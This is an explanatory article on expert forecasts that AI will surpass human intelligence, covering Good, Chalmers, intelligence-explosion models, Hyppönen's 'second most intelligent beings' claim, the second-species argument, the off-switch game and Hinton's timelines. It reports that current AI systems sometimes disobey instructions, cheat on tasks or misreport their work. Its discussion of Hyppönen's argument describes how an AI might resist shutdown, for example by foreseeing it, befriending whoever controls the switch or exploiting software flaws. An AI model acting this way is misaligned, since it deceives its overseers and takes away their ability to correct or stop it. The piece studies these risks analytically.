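# Expert forecasts that AI will surpass human intelligence, and how AI safety writers have judged them

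## What a forecast of smarter-than-human AI claims

For more than sixty years, people who work with computers have forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) will exceed human intelligence. Some give a year, some give a probability, and some say only that AI is heading that way. The forecasts matter to AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, because they inform estimates of how much time there is to prevent that harm. Writers in the field both make such forecasts and criticize other people's.

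A forecast of this kind can contain up to three claims: that machines can surpass people in intelligence, that they will do so by some date, and that people will then lose their present position in the world. These claims rest on different evidence, and one can be wrong while another is right. The statistician I. J. Good made or touched on all three in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind, and he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He expected people to benefit only if the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Nobody had built such a machine by the end of the century, so his date was wrong, but this does not show that such a machine is impossible or tell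 us whether one would be docile.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defended the first claim by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that this emulation would be a human-level AI. The mathematician Roger Penrose has argued that no computer could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replied that the machine need not be an ordinary computer, since engineers could in principle use whatever physical processes the brain uses. Other philosophers, including John Searle, object that an emulation might have no mind. Chalmers set that objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, so on his reading a forecast of smarter-than-human AI does not require conscious machines.

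David Chalmers kept his argument separate from his estimate of the date. In 2010 he would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, yet he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He also added the phrase "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to build further ones, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. A forecaster who names a year without such a proviso is also assuming that no defeater will occur.

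The third claim needs premises about what the machines will aim at and how much people will let them control. In 1959 Irving John Good wrote that the arrival of self-designing machines might lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the matter. The next section's discussion of Mikko Hyppönen covers the modern version, in which humans become the second most intelligent beings on Earth.

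### What counts as surpassing people

Forecasters attach their dates to several milestones, and the bars differ a good deal in height.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most common term in these forecasts, and its meaning is the least settled. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organization RAND, mostly uses it for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places AGI at roughly the intelligence of the median human.

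In its large surveys of AI researchers, the AI Impacts project uses high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as its milestone, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks separately about full automation of labor, when every occupation can be fully automated. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used HLMI to mean something much easier to achieve, a machine that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person.

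Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Chalmers set an even higher bar, requiring a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Current debate uses the word more loosely. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) applies it to a system that could fully automate AI research, whether or not it could do everything else.

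Some researchers think the vocabulary cannot be fixed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that AGI has no shared referent, so the same system can pass under one test and fail under another. When a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early language model in 2023, people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and doubt that humans are general. They prefer to speak of an intelligence that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do. These criticisms weaken forecasts that name specific tasks much less than forecasts that rely on the label alone.

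### Median, mode and "10% chance by"

A careful timeline, or forecast of a date, gives probabilities for a range of years. Here is an invented example of what a forecaster might write in December 2026 for some milestone.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 8% | 12% |
| 2029 | 14% | 26% |
| 2030 | 12% | 38% |
| 2031 | 9% | 47% |
| 2032 | 6% | 53% |
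| 2033–2040 | 22% | 75% |
| After 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Never | 10% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2029. The median, the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, is 2032. The first year by which the chance is at least 10% is 2028. A journalist could therefore report that this person expects the milestone in 2028, 2029 or 2032, and each figure would be quoted correctly. The average year is undefined because the forecast includes some probability that the milestone never happens.

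The mode usually makes the best headline, but it is easy to misjudge afterwards. If no such machine exists by the end of 2029, that does not refute the forecaster, who gave that outcome a 74% chance. The median will also move even if nothing else happens. Removing the first three rows, rescaling the rest to 100%, and spreading the 22% evenly over its eight years puts the new median in 2036. A forecaster's median date may therefore move four years later over three years without any change in their opinion of the technology.

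### Capability, deployment and transformation

Two forecasters can share a definition of smarter-than-human AI and still be predicting the dates of different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three such events. The first is the existence of a capability in at least one system, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when businesses and the public have that capability in widely used products. The third is societal transformation, which begins when the effects are measurable in productivity, labour markets, national security or the balance between states.

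The gaps between these events can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the gaps will be as long for AI. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Safety writers often have other events in mind. Mowshowitz lists, among others, the moment when humans are out of the loop in AI research and a "Point of No Return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. That point could come well before anyone notices it in economic statistics.

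Better definitions would settle "some, but not all" of the disagreement over timelines, according to the RAND review. In one survey, the median dates for HLMI and for full automation of labor are 69 years apart, though the two sound nearly alike. But people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, also reach very different conclusions. The review attributes the remaining disagreement to three questions of fact: whether present methods, given more computing power and data, are enough to reach AGI; how fast a finished capability would spread through the economy; and how quickly AI would improve once it matched people.

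The review's four authors disclose that large language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting, while the authors directed, checked and revised the work. The drafts contained wrong and sometimes non-existent citations, and each author then checked every reference. The authors saw no sign that the models' errors leaned in one direction, but models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of a text that assesses those companies' own forecasts. The published version still defines HLMI in two incompatible ways, as outperforming humans at every task and as matching a typical human in most professions. The review is most useful as a guide to the literature and contains no new evidence about dates.

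### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The question of how fast AI would improve after matching people goes back to Good's paper. His argument runs as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
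4. Each better machine could in turn design a better one still.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good left step 4 unstated. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes it as a loop in which one AI creates a second, which creates a third, and so on. The argument is weak where it moves from step 4 to step 5. Suppose that a machine of ability 100 builds one of 110, which builds one of 115, which builds one of 117.5, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine improves on its maker, but none ever reaches 120. To get an explosion, Good also has to assume that the returns to self-improvement don't shrink too fast.

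Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety, recast Good's paragraph as a question about the returns on reinvesting intelligence in making more of it. The question is commonly written as the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is the AI's ability, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly present ability drives further progress. If r is below 1, ability may keep rising, but its percentage growth rate falls. If r is exactly 1, ability grows exponentially, like compound interest. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and in the equation A becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally; the model would stop fitting reality before then.

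The evidence on whether real AI research lies above the threshold is thin. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews it using a closely related measure, the returns to research effort, whose threshold is also 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated these returns from historical data for three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If those values held after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would run ten times faster within about a year and a half. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly concluded in 2025 that feedback could outrun diminishing returns. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a reply to Chalmers and Bostrom, argues that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions without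 enough support. The estimates from three subfields are a partial answer, but they come from a period when humans did nearly all the work.

Limited computing hardware could also easily hold back an intelligence explosion. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on that hardware, and a million AI researchers would still have to share the available chips. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an explosion driven by better software alone looks possible if extra thinking can readily replace experiments. If it cannot, the hardware caps the useful research effort, and an explosion would need returns to research so high that a fixed staff of human researchers could have set one off without AI's help. The paper considers returns that high fairly implausible. Nobody yet knows which case holds, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing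 power mixed.

The time each round of the loop takes is a further limit. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff imagined AI workers whose speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord shows that this works only if the rounds keep getting shorter without limit. If every round takes at least some minimum time, growth can be faster than exponential but can't become infinite in a finite time. Training runs for leading models can take three months or more, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time per round could shrink towards zero.

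He also has a reservation about what A measures. Much of the recent modelling assumes an AI that does research as well as a person and examines how efficiently it could run. Greater efficiency then means more workers of the same quality, which Ord calls a labour explosion, whereas Good expected the machines to get smarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both kinds of improvement together and again finds an explosion only where the limiting returns exceed 1.

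*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that gains over a few generations do not establish that the acceleration will last. Readers can apply this to a forecast by looking at the interval between its dates for AGI and superintelligence. A forecaster can expect AGI soon without believing in an intelligence explosion, but one who expects superintelligence within a few months of AGI is assuming an explosion, and it is fair to ask for the evidence.

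### Who forecasts, and who judges

The following sections cover forecasts by a security researcher, AI scientists, inventors and technology executives, the heads of AI companies, thousands of researchers who answered surveys, and professional forecasters. Some of the professionals are superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics. The forecasters differ in what they know and in their interests. The firms that invest most in AI often have the shortest timelines, as Sarma and colleagues observe, so their spending does not independently confirm their forecasts.

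"AI safety writers" here means researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities, authors on forums such as LessWrong, and newsletter writers. Much of the influential work on timelines has appeared on blogs, forums and research groups' websites, and relatively little in academic journals. On these sites, people criticize work quickly and publicly but rarely review it formally.

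Many people belong to both groups. Chan and colleagues include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and several full-time researchers on AI risk. Mowshowitz spends much of his newsletter assessing other people's forecasts. In November 2026 he agreed with the direction of a recent round of shorter timelines, but complained that some readers now took superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He put the chance of a system in 2027 that could take over AI research at somewhat under 50%.

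### Where AI stands in December 2026

Most of the forecasts in the following sections are older than the figures below, and some are much older. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues report that the AI share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed on its own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The best systems can now finish AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023.

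Current AI systems remain uneven. They sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that the newest systems are probably getting close.

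## Mikko Hyppönen: humans as the second most intelligent beings

Mikko Hyppönen, a Finnish security researcher who has worked on malware since 1991, forecasts that people will become the second most intelligent beings on the planet. He spent 34 years at F-Secure and its successor WithSecure, then moved in 2025 to Sensofusion, which makes drone detection systems. His former company began using machine learning to detect malware in about 2005, so he has long known AI as a working tool, but he does not build the general-purpose models that his forecast concerns. Geoffrey Hinton has used almost the same words, and the next section covers his reasons.

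### What he said between 2019 and 2026

In October 2019 Hyppönen thought that true AI was a long way off. He thought superhuman intelligence would most likely come from simulating a human brain, which he said would take "20 to 30 years". He worried most about how governments would react. In Computer Weekly's *AI may open dangerous new frontiers in geopolitics*, he imagined a state or a company announcing that it would unveil a superhuman AI within a month. Rivals would conclude that the AI's owner was about to win every later competition and every war. They would do whatever it took to steal the technology and, if they failed, would try to destroy it.

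This warning depends on much less than the forecast does, because rivals only have to believe the announcement. A bluff or an honest mistake could start the same crisis. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a similar standoff in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but they hoped that the threat of sabotage would deter states from racing for superintelligence. Hyppönen's experience gives some reason to doubt the plan's reliance on cyberattacks. In *Mikko Hyppönen* (2023), an interview for the investment firm Baillie Gifford, he said that cyberweapons have no deterrence value because they last perhaps 12 to 36 months and states can't display them in a parade.

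Hyppönen's book *If It's Smart, It's Vulnerable* came out in English in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. In it, he described an AI that improves its own code until nobody understands it. He wrote that if people became "the second most intelligent creatures on the planet", their existence might be at risk. *AI to render humans 'second most intelligent creations'* (Tredger, 2023) quotes that passage and a line from his June 2023 keynote in South Africa: "Eventually, mankind will emerge as the second most intelligent creation."

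Tredger's summary of the rest of the keynote is less reliable. Tredger describes a race between humans and bots to reach AGI first, which makes no sense if AGI is a kind of machine. Hyppönen probably meant a race between organisations. Hyppönen's slides for another keynote that year, at the Troopers security conference, list OpenAI's promise to stop its own work and assist any other organisation that got close to AGI first. The same slides depict superhuman intelligence curing cancer, fixing the climate, ending poverty and hunger, and making people interplanetary.

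He gave his fullest account of this reasoning to Baillie Gifford in March 2023. He said computers would eventually be able to simulate a human brain, then run it 1,000 times faster, then a billion times faster, at which point humans would be the second most intelligent beings. Putting a superior intelligence into one's own biosphere sounded to him like "a basic evolutionary mistake", though he thought the result would probably be either very good or very bad. The interviewer paraphrases him as saying the threat was decades or hundreds of years away.

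He often talks about AI without mentioning any of this. Nordic Business Forum's *Mikko Hyppönen* (2023) summarises a keynote about deepfakes, phishing and the risk to companies that adopt AI too late. In Heise's *These are the acute dangers of open source AI systems* (2024), he said that containing AI was important but not a short-term issue, and "not really something I'm very concerned about". Gonzales's *Black Hat 2025* (2025) reports that he called AI the biggest technological revolution of his life at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. IT Brew's *At Black Hat, security pros say defenders have AI edge against adversaries* (2025) reports that he told the same audience he was losing count of the previously unknown software flaws that language models had found, and that AI was one of the few fields where defenders were ahead. Neither account of the speech includes the forecast.

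Hyppönen returned to the idea in March 2026 at CyberNova, a security event that the Belgian technology festival SuperNova helped to launch in Antwerp. In *From Viruses to Cyberwar*, Willems asked him whether AI was hype or a real revolution. Hyppönen replied that it was real, and that he was excited to be alive in "the defining years where we might become the second most intelligent being". In 2023 he had said that this would happen eventually. In 2026 he was less certain that it would happen, but seemed to expect it much sooner if it did. However, he was answering in a rapid-fire round, so the remark is not good evidence that he had revised his timeline.

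### The steps of his argument

Hyppönen has never set the whole argument out in one place. Put together from the book and the interviews, it goes like this.

1. Machines reach human ability, either because computers become powerful enough to simulate a brain or because AI learns to program.
2. They then improve quickly. The simulated brain runs on faster hardware, or the programming AI writes better versions of itself.
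3. People stop understanding how the machines work.
4. People can't rely on switching them off, because the machines foresee the attempt.
5. The machines end up more powerful than their makers, as children do, and humans come second.

Steps 1 and 2 do not draw on security practice. The self-improving program is Good's 1965 argument without the assumption about returns that Good also needed. The simulated brain resembles Chalmers's emulation with a faster clock. At 1,000 times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in just under nine hours, and at a billion times, in about three hundredths of a second. That would be a huge advantage in work that requires only thinking, but the mind would still have to wait for experiments and deliveries. Whether a very fast but otherwise ordinary mind is more intelligent than a person depends on the definition of intelligence, which Hyppönen does not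 give.

Hyppönen's background helps with step 3, in which people stop understanding the AI. He learned his trade by reverse engineering, which means taking malicious programs apart to find out what they do. This is possible because a program consists of explicit instructions. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can yet read those in the same way. In the book, people lose their understanding only after the AI has rewritten itself. But Hyppönen was already calling existing systems black boxes by March 2023, so this step does not depend on self-improvement.

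Step 4 is the closest to what security researchers do every day. Attackers change an attack when defenders detect it, and they target people when software becomes harder to break. Hyppönen told Willems how intruders, who he believes were working for a state, spent months befriending the main developer of XZ, an open-source compression tool, until they could alter the tool themselves. If an AI were trying to avoid being shut down, it might befriend whoever could switch it off.

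This experience also counts against step 4. In the 2026 interview, Hyppönen explained that AI can learn what is normal from five years of a company's logs and then flag anything strange. Attackers, he said, find it very hard to avoid looking strange. People could monitor an AI the same way. He believes defenders are doing well against human attackers who use AI, and he gives no reason why people guarding an AI would do so much worse. His best-known saying, that anything smart is vulnerable, applies to the AI as well as to the off switch.

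The comparison with children in step 5 makes loss of control sound natural but leaves open whether it would be dangerous. Parents do lose control of their children, and most come to no harm from them. But children share their parents' biology and grow up among people, while AI systems share none of that biology.

### What is lost without a date

The only forecast Hyppönen dated was for brain simulators, which would arrive between 2039 and 2049. He allowed for "some other mechanism", and the progress since then has come from language models, which do not simulate a brain. His forecast that humans will come second has no date beyond "eventually", so no year can prove it wrong, and it does not help anyone decide what to do now. In 2024, for example, he ranked deepfakes above the containment of AI. Whether that is sensible or reckless depends on whether the superior machine is a century or five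 years away, and his listeners cannot tell which he believes.

His forecasts about crime are much easier to check. In 2019 he had not seen a single case of attackers using AI. In August 2022, in SC Media's *Mikko Hyppönen*, he said that criminals would begin using it "in a year or two". By the following year, in Forcepoint's *The Spark of an AI Article in 1983, with Mikko Hypponen*, he was describing real malware that used a language model to rewrite its own code. By his own account, then, that forecast came true on time. But he also admitted to Baillie Gifford that ChatGPT had become good at finding security flaws much sooner than he had expected. In the book he had written that his generation would be remembered as the first to go online, but he told Forcepoint that he had got this crucial fact wrong and that it might be remembered instead as the first to have AI. If the pace of AI surprised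 him in his own field, his sense of its pace in other fields deserves less trust.

The forecast has no date, and no test for whether it has come true. In *The Future*, a chapter of his book on O'Reilly's site, Hyppönen recalls reading in a Finnish magazine as a boy that computers would one day beat the greatest chess grandmaster and would then outsmart humans. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but by then people saw it as just a very powerful calculator. The magazine had correctly predicted the chess victory but misjudged what it would mean. Without such a test, people could similarly dispute which being is the most intelligent on the planet long after the machines in question exist.

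Two other researchers with a background in computer security have been more specific. Nicholas Carlini, known for his attacks on machine-learning systems, published *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* in March 2025, around the time he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. He wrote that he had "very wide error bars". He would not be surprised if language models did most economically useful cognitive work better than human experts within three to five years, or if in five years they had only become cheaper and better in ordinary ways, without upending the world. Carlini assigns no probabilities to the two outcomes, and a forecast that allows for both is hard to get badly wrong. But the forecast period ends in 2030, and the forecast implies that nobody should make plans that work in only one of the two cases.

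Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on cybersecurity and AI safety, said on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024 that there is a 99.9% chance AI will destroy humanity within a hundred years. He argues that nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligence indefinitely, and that a single failure could be enough to destroy humanity.

Much of that 99.9% comes from the length of the period. If the yearly risk is a constant p, the chance of getting through a century is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which equals 0.1% when p is about 6.7%. Even a risk of 1% a year would add up to 63% over the century. But a constant risk means that people learn nothing useful about controlling AI in a hundred years. Yampolskiy does doubt that they can learn enough, but control could still be possible even though no one has proved that it is.

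Yampolskiy also points out that people can change their passwords and replace their cards after an ordinary break-in, but might not get another try after losing control of a superintelligence. This is a problem for Hyppönen's optimism, which is based entirely on harms that people could recover from. He told Willems that he is an optimist because the benefits of electricity, mobile phones, social media and cloud services have outweighed the harms, and in the outbreaks he describes from his career, people repaired the damage and built better defences.

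Carlini's position best fits what security research can teach about AI. Working in security gives people a good sense of how systems fail and how adversaries behave, but no special knowledge of when AI will surpass human ability. Of the three, only Carlini states uncertainty that reflects this.

### The second-species argument

No prominent AI safety writer appears to have answered Hyppönen by name. Reporters and conference hosts repeated his remark with little challenge; Willems called it interesting and moved on to the next question. But safety writers had been making the same claim for years, usually more carefully, and their discussion of its weak points applies to his version too.

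In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in a 2015 talk why the chimpanzees had not "flicked the off switch to humanity". He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do so much better. Hyppönen's remarks about the off switch closely follow Bostrom's. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo wrote that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth, whereas Hyppönen says second most intelligent.

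AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* collects these passages and sets the argument out as premises ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). Its version puts loss of control and loss of value into one premise. It is easier to test with the two apart:

1. Humans control the world, and usually get their way against other animals, because of their superior cognitive abilities.
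2. A new "species" with superior cognitive abilities would take that control away from humans.
3. AI will become such a species.
4. AI in control would not bring about what people value.
5. So humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value.

Hyppönen asserts premise 3 and something close to premise 2. He does not assert premise 4, because he thinks the outcome could be very good.

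Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, calls this argument the most succinct case for worrying and uses it when he has only two sentences: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." But he also says that it is "very far from airtight logic".

### Human dominance and culture

The most serious objection AI Impacts lists is that humans may owe their position less to individual intelligence than to culture, meaning the ability to communicate and to store what they learn. People had brains much like today's for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed or built a city. Over that time, the stock of knowledge and tools grew, and so did the number of people who could cooperate. A person alone in a forest is no great threat to a gorilla.

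The usual reply is that culture depends on cognitive abilities. Chimpanzees live in groups and learn from one another, but they do not build up knowledge over generations as people do, and language is a large part of the difference. AI also has access to human culture, since developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing. Ngo adds, in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), that AI systems could copy themselves and learn from one another, so they might be better at culture than people.

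This reply keeps the premise but changes the comparison. If organised groups hold the power, an AI has to outdo organised humanity, not just be cleverer than any one person. Hyppönen's phrase compares kinds of beings, and machines could be the most intelligent beings on the planet for some time while people still ran it.

Another objection on the AI Impacts page is that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any clear sense. This objection is weaker than it looks, because elephants and moths hardly compete for anything. The premise concerns conflicts, such as those over land, in which people can plan against an animal that cannot plan against them. A more basic weakness of the premise is that only one species has ever reached the human position, so we cannot check the explanation against a second case.

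### Intelligence and power

Calculators beat every human at sums, as AI Impacts notes, but they have no authority over people. Power depends on money, legal authority, physical force and other people's consent, and the most intelligent people rarely have the most of these. Hyppönen's own remarks support both sides of the question of whether intelligence brings power. He complained to Willems that parliaments around the world contain very few engineers, so people who do not understand technology make the rules for it. In the same interview, he said that large technology companies hold more political power than many small countries.

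Ngo's version deals with the calculator example by specifying more precisely which abilities matter. They are the ones people use to gain and keep control, such as planning, persuasion, research and running organisations. A machine that beat people at all of these would be in a very different position from a calculator, though it would still start without property, legal rights or a body.

People may also make AI hard to switch off by coming to depend on it. Hyppönen observes that a sufficiently useful technology becomes mandatory. Cities got electricity grids about 150 years ago, and a modern society now stops when the power fails. He thinks the same is starting to happen with generative AI. If so, the off switch could become useless even if the machine did nothing to protect itself, because using the switch would do too much damage. This is a better reason to distrust the switch than the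 one in his book, since it rests on something that has already happened with other technologies. But societies depend on the electricity grid without being controlled by it, because dependence gives power only to someone or something able to exploit it. Premise 2 therefore requires a machine that has aims as well as a strong position.

### Whether AI will surpass people

Critics of premise 3 sometimes object to the word "surpass". According to a 2026 article from the University of Sydney, the word assumes a ladder of intelligence that does not exist. Ability does vary from task to task, in people and even more in machines, and an AI can be far ahead of humans at one task and behind them at another. Hyppönen's ranking does seem to assume a ladder. Ngo's version does not, because it is only about whether AI will be better at a particular set of tasks.

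The Sydney article also objects that AI models do not improve themselves. They help to produce training data and software, but a model never edits its own internal numbers as it runs, and people start every round of training. This is a fair correction to the picture of a program rewriting itself, but the second-species argument does not depend on that picture. An AI that wrote the code and designed the training for its successor would have the same effect, and people could still start each round long after they stopped understanding it.

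In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Newport (2026) goes further, writing that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or even whether one is possible, and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. He dismisses recursive self-improvement as a trope from the 1960s. The idea's age is not evidence against it, and the figures from Chan and colleagues in the previous section show that AI already does a growing part of AI research. Newport could answer that completing research tasks is different from finding the new ideas he thinks are missing. Whether AI can find such ideas is an open question, and premise 3 depends on the answer more than on any argument about gorillas.

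In Hyppönen's old field, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used AI models to find 15 previously unknown flaws in 188 large open-source code bases, according to a June 2025 paper that IT Brew describes. Attackers use such flaws to break into computers, which is one way a machine could get around an off switch, so the result is somewhat relevant to step 4 of his argument. It provides almost no evidence about persuasion, running an organisation or most of the other abilities in Ngo's version.

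### Machines that people design

The main reason to think that the comparison with other species fails at premise 4 is that people design AI, whereas nobody designed humans to suit gorillas. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, but engineers need not build one into a machine. The University of Sydney article similarly says that AI systems have no goals of their own and act only on those that people give them.

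The economist Edoardo Campanella draws the opposite lesson in Project Syndicate's *Which AI Risks Matter?*. The ancestors of gorillas produced a cleverer species by chance, he writes, while humans risk doing it "not by accident, but by design". Design helps only if the designers get what they intended. Developers of language models choose the training data, reward some kinds of behaviour and test the results, but current systems still sometimes disobey instructions or cheat. Even a goal that people gave the machine can lead to conflict, because the machine cannot finish its task once it is off and so has a reason to avoid shutdown.

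In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he says that there is no real engineering plan for human survival that he could criticise. He admits that he could not refute every hopeful idea, but says that none has stood up to sceptical examination. Premise 4 does not follow from this, because a lack of plans does not make failure certain. But his claim does weaken the objection from design, which assumes that somebody knows how to design such a machine safely.

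Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell worked out part of what a safe design would need in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). They imagine a robot considering an action without knowing its value to the owner, u. The robot can act at once, which is worth the average of u. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and let the owner decide. An owner who judges correctly will allow the action only when u is positive, so letting the owner decide is worth the average of whichever is larger, u or 0. This is never less than the value of acting at once or switching off.

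Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth −2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20), and switching off is worth 0. Letting the owner decide is worth +6 (0.6 × 10), because the owner stops the action in the bad case. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, however intelligent it is, which contradicts Hyppönen's step 4 as a general rule. The robot loses this reason if it becomes certain what its owner wants, and it can have a reason to disable the switch if the owner often makes mistakes. Nobody yet knows how to train a large model to be reliably uncertain in this way about what people want.

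## Geoffrey Hinton: why digital minds would learn more than ours

Geoffrey Hinton helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for that work. A neural network consists of simple units joined by adjustable connections, and it learns as training strengthens some connections and weakens others. For most of his career, Hinton thought these models were less powerful than the brain. In the spring of 2023, aged 75, he changed his mind, left Google and began to warn the public. He expects the same outcome as Hyppönen, but bases his argument on how digital systems learn.

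The phrase about second place came from the reporter Scott Pelley. In October 2023, after Hinton told him that AI would become conscious in time, Pelley asked whether humans would be the second most intelligent beings on the planet. Hinton's entire answer was "Yeah," according to the CBS News transcript, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023). Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*, reported that AI's self-awareness would put humans second. Hinton's argument about learning does not depend on the machines being aware of anything.

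### How his dates moved

In March 2023 Hinton said that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. The University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* quotes both figures. By May he was saying, "I have suddenly switched my views," in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). He now thought machines were very close to human intelligence and would go well beyond it.

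In June 2024, he told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that there was a 50-50 chance of AI becoming more intelligent than people within 20 years. That December, in Stockholm for the Nobel ceremony, he gave a 50% chance of AI becoming smarter than people in five to 20 years (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*). He then remembered that this was his guess from a year earlier and changed it to four to 19.

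| Date of statement | What he was dating | Estimate | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2023 | General-purpose AI | 20 to 50 years | About 2043–2073 |
| March 2023 | General-purpose AI | 20 years or less | By 2043 |
| June 2024 | AI more intelligent than people | 50% within 20 years | By 2044 |
| December 2024 | AI smarter than people | 50%, in four to 19 years | 2028–2043 |
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | 4 to 19 years, with a "good chance" of 10 or less | 2029–2044, perhaps by 2035 |
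| May 2026 | AI better than the best mathematicians | Within a decade | By 2036 |
| September 2026 | A possible catastrophe | Perhaps 10 years or less | By 2036 |

Most of the change in Hinton's forecast came at once, in early 2023. PPC Land, a marketing news site, described his April 2025 range as a significant acceleration since 2023, but the far end of the range had hardly moved. The real change was his remark about ten years or less. The range leaves unclear whether the other 50% falls entirely after 2043 or partly before 2028, and Hinton has not published a full probability distribution that would settle this.

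His statements in 2026 are harder to reconcile. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, reported on 1 June that Hinton had told a New York audience the week before that AI would outstrip the best mathematicians within a decade. He thought an AI to match Einstein might not come in the next few years but could well come within 20. In September he told the BBC that he had once thought a catastrophe was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thought it was perhaps 10 or less (reported in Chinese by 凤凰网, *"AI教父"辛顿*, 2026). By October he was saying that people had "a couple of years to adapt" to the "alien beings" they were creating (Constantin, *'We're creating alien beings'*, 2026). These can all be true, since a machine could be dangerous long before it equalled Einstein. But a reader who sees only the last statement may think Hinton expects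 superintelligence by 2028, which he has not said.

### Identical copies

Hinton's main argument concerns the weights, the numbers that set the strength of a network's connections. Because a digital network is just a set of such numbers, a company can run many exact copies of it. The copies can then learn together:

1. Every copy starts with the same weights.
2. Each copy processes different data. It uses backpropagation, a procedure that traces errors back through the network, to work out how each of its weights should change.
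3. The copies average their proposed changes.
4. Every copy applies the average, so they are all identical again and can repeat the process.

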